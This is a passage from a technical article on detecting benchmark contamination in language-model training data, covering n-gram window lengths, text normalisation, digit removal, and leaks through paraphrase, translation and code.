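The first term covers the case where the item's first n words are intact. The second covers the remaining cases, where the first intact run begins right after a changed word, at one of L − n positions. The table applies the formula to a 20-word item. For the 8-word window, the formula would count some cases twice because 20 is more than 2n, so the figures in the last column include a correction.

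| Share of words changed | One 13-word window survives | One 8-word window survives | Item still has a 13-word match | Item still has an 8-word match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 43% | 43% | 86% |
| 20% | 5.5% | 17% | 13% | 54% |
| 30% | 1.0% | 5.8% | 3.0% | 26% |

With one word in five changed, the 8-word check finds about four times as many of these copies as the 13-word check. The chance that a 13-word match survives rises from 13% to 33% when the item is 40 words long.

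Real generators do not change words independently. If a generator writes a new opening sentence and copies the rest, a long run stays intact, and the formula underestimates how likely the check is to catch the copy. Swapped names and numbers tend to be spread through the text, which makes long windows less likely to survive. In the baker question, changing the three numbers (15% of the words) leaves no 13-word window unchanged but leaves two 8-word windows, including "each afternoon how many loaves does she sell".

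That phrase also shows the drawback of a short window, since another arithmetic exercise about a baker could easily contain it. Singh and colleagues give a similar example from a benchmark of spatial puzzles, "is to the left of the red ball", which is eight words long and identifies no particular puzzle. Still shorter windows can make a check useless. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which describes a model that screens prompts for attacks, tried runs of four characters and found that they removed 92% to 96% of the candidate data.

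### Testing the choice with ConTAM

The formula cannot tell a developer whether the extra hits from a shorter window are leaks that matter. Singh and colleagues devised a method for finding out, the Contamination Threshold Analysis Method, or ConTAM. It rests on the idea that a good overlap measure flags the test items on which a model had an unfair advantage. The procedure has four steps:

1. Give every test item a score from 0 to 1 for its overlap with the training corpus.
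2. Pick a threshold. Items above it count as contaminated and the rest as clean.
3. Compute the estimated performance gain, which is the model's score on the whole benchmark minus its score on the clean items.
4. Divide this gain by its standard error, repeat for other thresholds, and keep the threshold with the highest ratio.

For example, if a model scores 60% on a whole benchmark and 52% on the clean items, the estimated gain is 8 points. This estimate shrinks if the measure flags the wrong items.

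Singh and colleagues applied this to 13 benchmarks and seven models: four sizes of Meta's Llama 1 and three of Pythia, an open model trained on The Pile. They compared windows of 8, 10, 13 and 20 tokens. On nearly every benchmark, windows longer than 8 missed items on which the models had done better than on the clean items. On PIQA, 67.9% of the items had some overlap at 8 tokens, but only 33.8% did at 10. For the largest Llama model, the estimated gain on PIQA was at most about 4 points with the three longer windows and higher with 8.

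PIQA is a doubtful example, however. OpenAI had seen the same pattern with GPT-3, which scored 89.9% on the dirty PIQA items and 79.3% on the clean ones. It suspected that the dirty questions were easier, because a model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar drop. Singh and colleagues add that they score PIQA by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to each answer, so a common phrase in the correct answer can raise the score without any leak. Their case for short windows is stronger because it also held on most of the other benchmarks.

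Eight was the shortest length they tried, so the result does not show that it is the best. They also counted in tokens, not words. Eight tokens are about six English words, below the minimum OpenAI set for GPT-3. GPT-3's thirteen words are about 17 tokens, near the long end of the range they tested.

#### Match rules

The way a check combines its matches also matters. GPT-3's successors commonly added up all the matching stretches of a test item, even if each came from a different document. Singh and colleagues proposed counting only the longest stretch. With this rule, a statistically significant gain appeared in 54 of 91 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 33 to 37 for the three older rules. On GSM8K, MATH and MBPP, only the longest-match rule showed any gain. Word problems contain many stock fragments such as "a mosaic with chips of", so a rule that adds up fragments can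 give a high score to a question that no training document contains.

Two other settings gave less expected results. Requiring an n-gram to occur at least five times in the corpus made the check miss items that had helped the models, so a single copy among more than a trillion tokens can matter. Allowing up to five mismatched tokens within a match made almost no difference, because it raised nearly all items' scores together and left their order the same. It allowed only substitutions, so it did not help the check find copies with inserted or deleted words.

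Decon scores extended matches similarly to the longest-match rule. The K2 team's run length of eight tokens is also the setting that did best in the ConTAM experiments.

#### How large were the gains?

Using the best measure for each benchmark, Singh and colleagues estimated that contamination had raised the largest Llama model's score by 18 points on HumanEval and 25 on Big Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. They argue that OpenAI and Google found little effect because their measures either missed too many leaked items or flagged too many harmless ones. Larger models gained more from the same leaked items in about half the cases. They gained less on benchmarks such as TriviaQA, probably because they already did well there.

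These estimates are probably too high. Picking the threshold with the most significant gain favours large values, and the method can't distinguish a leaked item from an easy one. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that a firm answer would require retraining a model without the flagged text. The models were also trained mostly on web text, and a check for matching tokens does not find paraphrases. ConTAM therefore provides little evidence about test items that a generator has reworded, though it does show that 13 is too long for copied fragments.

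### A newer test of cleaning rules

More recent work examines the similarity threshold instead of the window length. *What Should We Remove?* (2026) studies training problems for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and a program checks its answers. For each cleaning rule, the researchers sampled problems that the rule would delete and judged whether they had exposed a test item. With permissive similarity thresholds, most had not. These false removals generally became rarer as the threshold rose, but they still made up 20% of the sample at a threshold of 0.95 and 25% at 0.98. The increase may be due to chance, since the researchers report these only as sample rates.

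Many of the problems came from shared templates, with the same scenario and different numbers. *What Should We Remove?* does not count such a variant as contamination merely because it resembles a test item. By that standard, a copy of the baker question with new numbers would be a false positive if its writer had worked from a common template, and a leak if a generator had altered the original. The two texts could be identical, so a developer could not tell which of them is in the training data using either an 8-word or a 13-word window.

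## Why remove punctuation and digits before matching?

Normalisation removes differences that the developer considers irrelevant, such as punctuation, capitals and extra spaces, so a copy of a test item still matches after a website has reformatted it. Some developers also remove digits, so that a word problem matches a copy with different numbers. Removing digits finds more copies but can also make unrelated problems match, and researchers disagree about whether a problem with new numbers is a leak.

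### Punctuation, case and spacing

An n-gram program compares words character by character, so it treats "afternoon." and "afternoon" as different words. One such difference breaks a match just as a changed word would. Web pages and generators introduce many such differences, such as capitals in a heading, curly quotation marks or mathematical markup around a number. *Infini-gram*, for instance, lowercased the Pile's training documents to "capture more potential contaminations".

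Search engines removed punctuation and digits from text long before language model developers did. *A Survey on Information Retrieval, Text Categorization, and Web Crawling* (2012) describes deleting the full stops in "U.S.A" to get "USA". In its example of how this can go wrong, a search for a company called C.A.T returns every document that contains the word "cat". According to the survey, search engines usually dropped digits too, except in dates, times and amounts of money.

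How a program removes punctuation affects what matches. If it deletes commas, "1,000" becomes "1000", but if it replaces them with spaces, "1,000" becomes two words, "1 000". Only the second version would match a page that writes the number with a space. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) switched between commas and spaces in large numbers, changed capitalisation, and swapped abbreviations for full terms to produce copies of test items that overlap checks would miss. Normalisation can undo the first two changes but not the third.

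### What removing digits adds

The baker question from the earlier section has 17 words without its three numbers, so it has five 13-word windows. The table shows how many of those windows match after each kind of change a generator makes to the question.

| Change in the training text | Matching windows, digits kept | Matching windows, digits removed |
|---|---|---|
| All three numbers | 0 of 8 | 5 of 5 |
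| All three numbers, and "baker" becomes "grocer" | 0 of 8 | 3 of 5 |
| All three numbers, and "loaves" becomes "cakes" | 0 of 8 | 0 of 5 |
| Same numbers, written as "fourteen", "nine" and "six" | 0 of 8 | 0 of 5 |

Digit removal works well when the numbers are the only change, or almost. Replacing "loaves" with another product is enough to defeat it, because the word occurs twice and every 13-gram contains the second occurrence.

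Removing digits often misses numbers because they are written as words. In one GSM8K test question, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four, and sells the rest for $2 each. Removing digits deletes the 16 and the 2 but leaves "three" and "four". *ReverseMath* (2026), which describes a way to generate new mathematics problems from old ones, needed to find every number in a question, so it searched for numerals and for number words up to 100 in each language of its benchmarks. A decontamination program could use the same search to remove number words.

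Removing digits also shortens the test item. A 15-word question contains three 13-grams, but if three of its words are numerals, removing them leaves 12 words and no 13-grams, so the check would miss even a verbatim copy.

### How common is digit removal?

Published recipes seldom mention removing digits. GPT-3's filter removed case and punctuation, but OpenAI did not list digits. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, does say that the overlap analysis ignored "non-letter characters", which would include digits if taken literally. But the remark concerns a task in which the model strips inserted symbols from a word, so OpenAI probably meant punctuation and spaces.

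NVIDIA's *Downstream Task Decontamination*, which documents a tool modelled on GPT-3's filter, describes splitting text into words but does not mention removing digits. Nguyen and colleagues list four steps: standardising Unicode characters, lowercasing, splitting into tokens and removing stop words. Matches printed by other projects still contain numbers. The physics question in allenai's documentation for decon has lost its capitals and punctuation but keeps "focal length 20 cm", and the boat problem that Abdin and colleagues print for phi-4 matches on a phrase that includes "53 kg".

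These few cases suggest that digit removal was not part of the standard procedure that other developers took from GPT-3. They can't show how many developers remove digits, because most do not publish their normalisation in detail.

### TinyGSM

The best-documented example of digit removal comes from *TinyGSM* (Liu, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023), a dataset of 12.3 million generated word problems with Python solutions. The researchers wanted to find the smallest model that could score above 80% on GSM8K, a benchmark of primary-school word problems. GSM8K has about 1,300 test questions and 7,473 training questions. That was too little training data to train a model well, so they used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to write more.

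Liu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 one training question at a time and asked for ten similar problems. In one prompt, they asked for language that was "different and sufficiently rephrased" and invited GPT-3.5 to change "the scenario, story and quantities". About a third of the dataset came from versions of GSM8K questions with irrelevant information added, and for these they asked for new names and scenarios. GPT-3.5 wrote about 1,600 problems for each training question, for around $3,600 in total. Liu and colleagues discarded very short problems, problems without numbers, and solutions that did not run, but they did not check whether the remaining solutions were correct.

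Training on this data raised the GSM8K score of Phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, from 44.6% to 68.2%. When a second model of the same size chose the best of 48 attempts at each question, the score reached 81.5%, higher than GPT-3.5's 77.4%.

Liu and colleagues put no test questions in the prompts, but they worried that GPT-3.5 had been trained on the GSM8K test set and might reproduce parts of it. They therefore removed punctuation and numbers from the generated and test questions and looked for shared n-grams. They cite GPT-3 and two later Google models as precedents for the 13-gram window, but they cite no precedent for removing the numbers. Of 11.0 million unique generated questions, 22 shared a 13-gram with the test set, and about 38,000 (0.35%) shared an 8-gram.

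#### The printed matches

The paper prints four of the 22 matches with their numbers removed. The last column of this table estimates whether each pair would still have matched if the numbers had stayed in and differed between the two problems.

| Shared text | Length | What the two problems ask for | Match with numbers kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A closing question about splitting money equally | 14 words | Each person's share of lemonade sales; each person's share of money found in the street | Yes |
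| An opening about two cars on a highway | 20 words | How long one car can stop before the other catches up; how far apart the cars are after some hours | Yes |
| One brother's age relative to an older brother's | 13 words | The combined age in a riddle about Daniel's brothers; the total age of a group of brothers and sisters | Probably not |
| A discount on a book | 14 words | The original price, in both | Yes, by one word |

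Only the two book problems require the same calculation. The other pairs share a stock phrase or an opening scene but differ after that. The money pair, for instance, matches on "decided to split the money equally" and the usual question that follows, a passage with no numbers to remove.

Digit removal therefore did little in this small sample. It was probably necessary for only one match, the one about the brothers, and that was a false positive. In that match, the program also deleted the relationship that the problem depends on. After normalisation, one brother's age "is the age of the older brother", which makes no sense unless a fraction such as 1/2 originally came before "the age".

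#### What the count can establish

The count could have been as low as 22 in 11 million even if GPT-3.5 had drawn on memorized test questions. The prompts told it to change the wording, story and quantities, and an n-gram check detects only long stretches of unchanged wording.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the check does not protect against paraphrases. They considered comparing embeddings instead, which are lists of numbers that lie close together for similar texts. When they clustered embeddings from CodeGen 350M, a small code model, the clusters mostly reflected a question's topic rather than its mathematical structure. Two questions about bakeries might be grouped together even if one needs a multiplication and the other a percentage. They knew of no better method and called detecting anything beyond exact matches an open problem. A stronger embedding model might have done better,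 but they did not report trying one.

The paper gives no examples of the 38,000 8-gram matches. Most are probably stock phrases, but if one in a hundred were a close variant of a test question, there would be 380 close variants for a test set of about 1,300 questions. Reading a few hundred randomly chosen matches would have given a useful estimate of the actual share.

Some evidence suggests that the students learned more than the GSM8K test set. Without further training, the 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 75.6% on SVAMP, a set of 1,000 arithmetic problems that researchers made by varying simpler questions. Its second model again chose among its attempts. But SVAMP dates from 2021, so GPT-3.5 could have seen it too.

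### Emil and Diane

GSM8K's own training set contains close relatives of its test questions. Yang and colleagues give this example:

- In the test question, Emil is 19. When he turns 24, he will be half his dad's age and twice his brother's. What do the dad's and brother's ages add up to now?
- In the training question, Diane is 16. When she turns 30, she will be half Alex's age and twice Allison's. What do Alex's and Allison's ages add up to now?

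In five years, Emil will be 24, his dad 48 and his brother 12, so his dad and brother are now 43 and 7, a total of 50. In 14 years, Diane will be 30, Alex 60 and Allison 15, so Alex and Allison are now 46 and 1, a total of 47.

If a is the person's age now and b is the later age, the answer to both questions is

2b + b/2 − 2(b − a) = 2a + b/2.

The first two terms are the other two people's ages at the later date, and the third subtracts the years in between for each of them. The formula gives 38 + 12 = 50 for Emil and 32 + 15 = 47 for Diane.

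Despite this shared structure, the longest run of words the two original questions have in common is the eight-word phrase "what is the sum of the ages of". An 8-gram check would flag the pair, but a 13-gram check would miss it because none of the Emil question's 28 windows appears in the Diane question.

Removing the digits makes no difference. Yang and colleagues describe the pair as differing only in numbers, but that is true only of the calculation. The questions also use different names, and the Diane question gives her current age after the condition about the future instead of before it. Even the 8-gram match depends on a phrase that could occur in any problem about ages, so an 8-gram check would also flag many problems with a different structure.

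The pair also makes the TinyGSM result harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 with GSM8K's training questions, so the Diane question would have appeared in many prompts, and GPT-3.5 would have written variants with other people and other ages. One of these could come very close to the Emil question even if GPT-3.5 had never been exposed to the test set.

### Is a problem with new numbers contamination?

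Yang and colleagues lean towards treating such problems as contamination, though they call the question open. They argue that a model trained on such problems tends to memorise the solution and may do badly on problems outside the patterns it has seen. Its benchmark score would then be a poor measure of mathematical problem-solving. For example, a student that had learned the formula 2a + b/2 from the Diane question could answer the Emil question without working out anyone's age.

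*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* also takes a broad view, including "augmentations, and other derived samples" among the ways benchmark content gets into training data. A language model judges suspicious pairs and can label a pair "method leakage", which counts as contamination, or "style overlap", which does not. The Diane question would arguably be method leakage, since its solution shows how to solve the Emil question.

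Researchers worried about this before large language models existed. Several early programs for solving word problems were designed on the assumption that a similar equation template had appeared in training. *Unit Dependency Graph and its Application to Arithmetic Word Problem Solving* (2016) pooled existing problems, converted all quantities to digits and removed near-duplicates, which left 831 problems. It then created two subsets of 415 problems each, one with little shared vocabulary and one with few shared equation templates. It reported results on the full set and both subsets, so readers could see how much a program relied on familiar templates.

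The main argument against counting changed-number problems as contamination is that school mathematics tests are supposed to measure whether pupils can apply a known method to new numbers. A pupil who practises age problems and then solves one in an exam hasn't cheated. GSM8K also includes published training questions for developers to use. If the Diane question were contamination, anyone who trained a model on those questions would have contaminated the model. A strict rule could also remove a lot of useful practice material, because GSM8K problems need only 2 to 11 steps and elementary arithmetic offers a limited number of ways to combine them.

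The disagreement is partly about what the score is for. If the training data contains problems like the Diane question, a high GSM8K score can still show that a model solves familiar kinds of problems with new numbers, but it is much weaker evidence that the model can solve unfamiliar ones. Reporting a separate score for test items that don't closely resemble any in the training data, as the 2016 researchers did with templates, would let readers judge both abilities.

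A developer can also judge a match by where the training problem came from. Under the rule from Angulo and colleagues, an exposure is a leak if keeping the benchmark private would have prevented it. The Diane question is not a leak, because it belongs to the training portion, but a variant that a generator wrote from its memory of the Emil question is. Records of a problem's origin can sometimes distinguish the two cases. *daVinci-Prover* (2026), a report on training models to write computer-checked proofs, treats an exact record linking a training problem to a benchmark as a confirmed match.

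### Where normalisation does harm

#### Arithmetic and numerical answers

With its digits and punctuation removed, "What is 48 plus 76?" becomes "what is plus". This is too short to match anything on its own, but a worksheet with five such sums becomes "what is plus" repeated five times, which matches every other worksheet of the same kind. Multiple-choice options have a similar problem. Four answers of 10, 20, 30 and 40 cm become "a cm b cm c cm d cm", eight words that would match any question with four answers in centimetres.

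Replacing numbers with a placeholder keeps their positions but does not prevent this kind of match. With "#" as the placeholder, the four options would become "a # cm b # cm c # cm d # cm", and so would the options of any other question with four answers in centimetres.

Digit removal can also delete the answer to a test item. *Olmo 3* illustrates decon's format with a question about the year the Eiffel Tower was completed, and the entire answer is "1889". Decon looks near the question for the exact tokens of short answers like this. When an item has a question, an answer and a passage, the answer initially counts for 20% of the score. If decon removed digits first, it could not distinguish a page with the question and this answer from a page with only the question.

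#### Code and formulas

Punctuation carries much of the meaning in code. The expressions "a[i + 1]" and "a[i - 1]" refer to different elements of a list, but removing punctuation turns both into "a i 1". One solution is to compare only the descriptions of programming problems. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023), the paper on Microsoft's small coding model phi-1, did this for HumanEval and a set of generated exercises. Four HumanEval problems shared a 13-gram with an exercise, and the researchers judged all four to be false positives. One of the problems defines an integer's frequency as the number of times it appears in a list, wording that would fit many other exercises.

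GPT-3's symbol insertion task shows the harm in ignoring punctuation. The model has to recover a word such as "baker" from "b.a!k/e.r", which has extra symbols between the letters. The symbols make the task difficult, but OpenAI's overlap analysis ignored them. It therefore found a lot of overlap that had no effect on GPT-3's score, which *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* attributes to "many spurious matches".

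Normalization can change a formula's meaning even if the digits stay. Removing punctuation makes "(a + b)c" and "a + bc" identical. NFKC, the Unicode normalization form that Nguyen and colleagues use, turns full-width digits into ordinary ones, which helps match copies from East Asian websites. But it also turns superscripts into ordinary digits, so "5²" becomes "52".

*daVinci-Prover* describes a more careful approach for theorems in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The program removes comments and the proof itself, standardises the Unicode characters, replaces the theorem's name with a neutral one, and then looks for an exact match of the remaining statement. A match counts automatically only if the statement has at least 20 tokens and 80 characters, because short statements are often generic. For problems in ordinary language, the team used a normalisation designed for mathematics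 and required the complete problem to match, with at least 12 content tokens. People reviewed approximate matches by hand. The procedure found 29 of 2,137 benchmark problems (1.36%) in the training data before filtering. By design, it would not automatically remove a benchmark problem whose numbers had been changed.

#### Keeping the digits and tolerating small changes

A developer who wants to catch changed numbers without deleting them can use fuzzy matching, which measures how many characters two texts have in common. *OpenThoughts* (2025), on training data for reasoning models, combines this with an n-gram check. Its measure uses the longest sequence of characters that occurs in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily without gaps:

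similarity = 2 × length of that sequence ÷ total length of both texts.

The baker question has 99 characters. Changing 14, 9 and 6 to 15, 8 and 7 alters three of them, so the similarity is 2 × 96 ÷ 198, or 0.97. The same change alters every 13-word window.

To tune the check, the OpenThoughts researchers altered benchmark questions. One type of alteration replaced words with synonyms, variables with other variables, and numerical expressions with equivalent ones. The final version of the check missed 12 of 3,092 altered questions and wrongly removed 1.4% of clean samples. Lowering the similarity threshold or shortening the n-grams raised the false-positive rate significantly. Because equivalent expressions leave the answer unchanged, this test does not measure how well the check finds problems with new numbers and a new answer.

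## Which copies of test questions does the check miss?

A 13-gram check misses any leak that shares no run of thirteen words with the test item. *K2-Horizon* acknowledges that its scan, which uses a shorter window, will not find paraphrased or translated test items. The table gives an example of each main kind of missed leak. The French sentence and the line of C are invented.

| Kind of leak | Test item | Text in the training data |
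|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day" | "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day" |
| Translation | "A baker sells 14 loaves each morning" | "Un boulanger vend 14 pains chaque matin" |
| Same program in another language | Python: `return sum(range(n + 1))` | C: `for (i = 1; i <= n; i++) total += i;` |
| Solution without its question | A request for the smallest number of squares that add up to a given number | A program that computes this, with no description |
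| Question too short to match | "How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11?" | The same question, word for word |

*Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting contamination from a model's internal activations, adds two more cases: the document a test item is based on, without the question, and later discussion of the benchmark. Problems that differ only in their numbers, which the previous section covered, can also get past the check.

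### Janet's ducks

In GSM8K's question about Janet's ducks, Janet has 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs left to sell at $2 each, so the answer is $18. Yang and colleagues give a paraphrase with the same numbers and answer. The table compares matching parts of the two versions.

| Original | Paraphrase | Longest shared run |
|---|---|---|
| "lay 16 eggs per day" | "produce 16 eggs each day" | 2 words |
| "eats three for breakfast every morning" | "consumes three of them for her morning meal" | 1 word |
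| "bakes muffins for her friends every day with four" | "uses four to bake muffins for her friends daily" | 4 words |
| "sells the remainder at the farmers' market daily" | "remaining eggs are sold at the daily farmers' market" | 2 words |
| "does she make every day at the farmers' market" | "that she earns at the farmers' market" | 4 words |

The original has 52 words and therefore 40 13-word windows, none of which appears in the paraphrase. The longest sequences of words the two share are "muffins for her friends" and "at the farmers' market".

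Paraphrases pass because the check compares words in order, while the test problem depends on quantities and how they relate. An ordinary rewording replaces or moves a word every few words, which leaves no long run of words intact. A shorter window doesn't solve this. The 7-gram stage that Abdin and colleagues used for phi-4 would miss the pair, as would a 5-gram check. A 4-gram check would find it but also flag any page with the phrase "at the farmers' market".

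Lightly altered copies are easier to find. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), which describes a search tool that accepts similar words as well as identical ones, lists 36 test items that only this tolerant search flagged. One is an MMLU question about how a sender puts a message into words, pictures, symbols and music. The web copy has a stray "1" after "symbols". The digit prevents a match in every window that includes it, but the 19 words before it are intact, so a 13-gram check that needs only one match would catch this copy.

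### Training on a paraphrased test

Yang and colleagues tested whether undetected paraphrases matter. They used a language model to reword the test sets of three benchmarks, trained Meta's Llama 2 and CodeLlama models on the reworded versions, and scored the models on the original questions.

| Model | Benchmark | Before | After training on paraphrases | After training on the test set itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
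| Llama 2 7B | MMLU | 45.3 | 82.0 | 100 |
| Llama 2 13B | MMLU | 54.8 | 85.9 | 100 |
| Llama 2 7B | GSM8K | 14.6 | 86.7 | 100 |
| Llama 2 13B | GSM8K | 28.7 | 95.3 | 100 |
| CodeLlama 7B | HumanEval | 32.9 | 67.7 | 100 |
| CodeLlama 13B | HumanEval | 36.0 | 81.1 | 100 |

GPT-4, then the strongest public model, scored 67.0 on HumanEval. *Catch me if you can!*, an LMSYS blog post by the same researchers, presents the result as the mock launch of a 13-billion-parameter model that matches GPT-4 and passes OpenAI's decontamination check.

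The MMLU figures in the table are for items with both the question and the answer options reworded. When Yang and colleagues reworded only the question, the 13B model scored 89.9, probably because it could recognise the correct option word for word.

These gains came from deliberately training the models on paraphrased test sets, with 16 passes through the set for MMLU. A generated dataset might include a few reworded test items among millions of other texts, and a student model might see each of them only once or twice. The experiment shows that a model can apply what it learned from a paraphrase to the original question, but not how much a few stray rewordings would raise its score.

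#### An F1 score of zero

Yang and colleagues also tested the checks themselves. They took three MMLU subjects and built 200 pairs of questions for each comparison: 100 pairs of a test item and its rewording, and 100 random pairs. They scored each method by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

The check in the first section's example, with 80% precision and 40% recall, has an F1 of 0.53. A check that finds no leaks has an F1 of 0. The 10-gram check scored 0 on the English paraphrases and Chinese translations in all three subjects, and on HumanEval problems reworded in Python or translated into C or JavaScript. Random guessing would have scored 0.5.

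A score of 0 was almost guaranteed, because the researchers had discarded rewordings that an overlap check could still detect. The test therefore doesn't show what share of a generator's ordinary rewordings the check would miss.

Even on verbatim copies, false positives kept the 10-gram check from a perfect score in two subjects. It scored 0.926 in abstract algebra and 0.816 in US history. For example, two unrelated algebra questions can have the same four options: "True, True", "False, False", "True, False" and "False, True". With their answer letters, the options form a run of twelve words, which is long enough for a 10-gram check to flag but too short for a 13-gram check.

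Developers still cite the absence of shared n-grams as evidence of clean data. *CHIMERA* (2026), on a generated dataset for training models to reason, compares its questions with two difficult benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. For each training question, the researchers found the most similar test question by

similarity = n-grams in both texts ÷ distinct n-grams in either text,

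and then averaged over the dataset. With 13-grams, the average was 0 for both benchmarks, and they concluded that contamination was unlikely to explain the student's gains. But the two versions of the Janet question also have a similarity of 0. The result is good evidence against verbatim copying and says almost nothing about paraphrase.

### Translations

A translated test question usually shares only names and numerals with the original, so an n-gram check in one language can't match the two. A student model that handles both languages may still learn the answer from the translation.

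In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on translations of the MMLU test set and scored it on the English original. Its score rose from 63.8 to 80.6 after training on the Spanish version, to 79.2 after French and to 71.1 after Chinese. Training on the English test set gave 98.0. The gains were generally larger for European languages, though the German version raised the score only to 65.3. Yao and colleagues suggest the gains may be larger because European languages share more word pieces with English. Training on the Chinese or Korean version of another benchmark, ARC-Challenge, lowered the English score. Yao and colleagues think poor translations may be to blame, since Llama 3 8B did the translating.

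As in the paraphrase experiments, Yao and colleagues trained the models until they had memorised the translated test. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026), Abbas, Shammaa and Awad varied the amount of exposure by fine-tuning four small models on English MMLU questions plus 0%, 10%, 50% or 100% of the test set in Arabic. Every model's English score rose with each increase. From no exposure to full exposure, Mistral 7B went from 57.7% to 69.0%, Llama 3.2 1B from 33.2% to 43.1%, and Qwen3 1.7B from 55.3% to 58.1%. Gemma 3 1B rose from 22.0% to 28.4%, but both figures are close to the 25% that guessing would give.

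Some of these gains may come from practice with multiple-choice questions, since no model was trained on Arabic questions from outside the test set. Results on XQuAD, a reading comprehension benchmark, were mixed, and Mistral's score collapsed at full exposure.

#### The same attacks in Russian and English

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* describes a model in actual use that was trained to detect attempts to override an assistant's instructions. The developers tested it on 4,417 such attacks in Russian and on an English version of the same attacks. Some of its training data came from the repository behind the Russian test set. After training, the developers scanned the training data for overlap with both test sets. They found overlap for at least 27.1% of the Russian attacks (about 1,200), but only 0.07% of the English ones (about three).

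The English figure is low because the scan compared text only within one language. The developers say this and warn that the figure doesn't show that the English test is independent of the training data. The model detected 99.9% of the Russian attacks and 88% of the English ones. Nobody trained a version without the shared repository, so it is unclear how much the Russian training examples helped with the English test. Removing the overlapping items from the Russian test made almost no difference to the score, because the model had missed only four attacks in total.

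#### Comparing the originals

A developer who translated the training data can search the untranslated originals instead. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models to reason in Greek, using questions translated from public English datasets. In one version of the data, they kept the English original beside each Greek question, so they could run an ordinary 13-gram check on the English text. It found no matches among more than 21,000 rows. This method can't catch a Greek version of a test item that a generator wrote from memory, because there is no English original to search. It also misses paraphrases.

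In the same project, fine-tuned models gained an advantage that involved no leaked questions. Models from one commercial family wrote the Greek solutions in the training data and also translated most of GSM8K into Greek for the test. The base model scored 95.6% on 250 questions translated by people and 90.7% on the machine-translated ones. After fine-tuning, one version scored 93.6% on the human translations and 95.3% on the machine translations. Kirouane and Petrocheilos conclude that fine-tuning had adapted the students to the translator's style of Greek. The machine-translated questions therefore made the fine-tuned model look better at mathematics than its base, even though it scored lower than the base on the human translations.

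### Programs and solutions

HumanEval asks for Python, but a solution in another programming language can use the same algorithm. Yang and colleagues translated the HumanEval problems and solutions into C and trained CodeLlama models on them. The 7B model's HumanEval score rose from 32.9 to 45.7, and the 13B model's rose from 36.0 to 48.2. These gains were roughly a third or less of those from training on reworded Python.

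Training data can also include a solution without its question. Developers who index only the questions will miss it, whatever their window length. Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, searched for the solutions instead. They counted the character edits needed to turn one program into the other, and they compared syntax trees, which represent a program's structure without its comments or names.

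One of the corpora they searched was The Stack, a large collection of public code. Its developers had already removed matches with HumanEval and MBPP by comparing strings, but Riddell and colleagues still found perfect matches for 18.9% of the HumanEval solutions and 20.8% of the MBPP solutions. Edit similarity and structural similarity each found copies that the other missed. For the problem about sums of squares in the table above, The Stack has a nearly identical program, most of which is commented out. Its edit similarity is 91 out of 100, but its structural similarity is 0 because a syntax tree leaves out comments.

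Short programs can also match by coincidence. One MBPP problem asks whether all the numbers in a list are different, and the standard solution compares the list's length before and after removing duplicates. The Stack has a function with the same structure that tests whether a graph is "simple", and its programmer had probably never seen the MBPP problem.

Even so, the matches seem to have helped. StarCoderBase, a model trained on The Stack, solved 41.6% of all the MBPP problems, but 33.8% of those left after Riddell and colleagues excluded problems with a perfect match in The Stack. Models trained on a different corpus generally did worse on the excluded problems than on the rest, which suggests that the excluded problems weren't easier.

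#### Indexing the answers

*MiST* (2026), a recipe for training cybersecurity models, adds the benchmarks' reference answers to the 13-gram index and removes any text with at least one match. The check removed about 3.78% of the candidate samples, a far higher share than the projects in the earlier table reported. Most of the removed samples were generated texts about entries in public catalogues of attack techniques and software vulnerabilities. Benchmark questions about the same entries use the same identifiers, so many of these matches may be false positives.

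Indexing the answers also works only if they are at least thirteen words long. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which describes a search index for very large text collections, checks only the question when a benchmark has both questions and answers, because an answer may be a single option or number. For example, finding "18" on a page doesn't show that the page contains the question about Janet's ducks.

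### Short questions

The question about multiples of 11, from the MATH benchmark, has nine words, too few for a 13-gram. An MMLU question about the meat in a Reuben sandwich has ten words. Adding its four answer options brings it to 19, but then the check catches a copy in the training text only if the copy includes some of the options.

Yang and colleagues found a text in FLAN, a collection of training examples for following instructions, that describes a sandwich, including its corned beef, and then asks what the meat is. A student model that trains on this text gets both the question and the answer.

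One remedy is to measure the window in characters. Infini-gram mini uses windows of 50 characters, and the question about multiples of 11 has 59, so the index can find a verbatim copy. But it would miss the reworded version in the MATH training portion, "How many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11?", which shares no run of more than two words with the original.

Using shorter windows for short questions produces false positives, and developers often respond by making the matching rule stricter. The decon tool requires a stronger match for short texts because, according to *Olmo 3*, they carry less information. The stricter rule makes sense for phrases like "which of the following is true", but it also makes a small edit more likely to hide a short question than a long one. The minimum of 12 content tokens in *daVinci-Prover* excludes the shortest questions from automatic matching.

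*Hubble* (2025) presents a set of models for studying memorisation. Its experiments required inserting test items into the training data a known number of times, so the items couldn't already be there. Deleting every document that contained a short test item might have removed too much text, so *Hubble* instead dropped any test item that already appeared verbatim. This method loses a few questions and doesn't catch paraphrases.

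### Rewordings in published datasets

The paraphrase experiments used test items that researchers had reworded on purpose. Yang and colleagues also looked for rewordings in training datasets that others had published. For each test item, they used embeddings to find the most similar training text, then asked GPT-4 whether the two posed the same problem.

| Training data | Benchmark | Test items with a match | Share |
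|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAlpaca | HumanEval | 21 of 164 | 12.8% |
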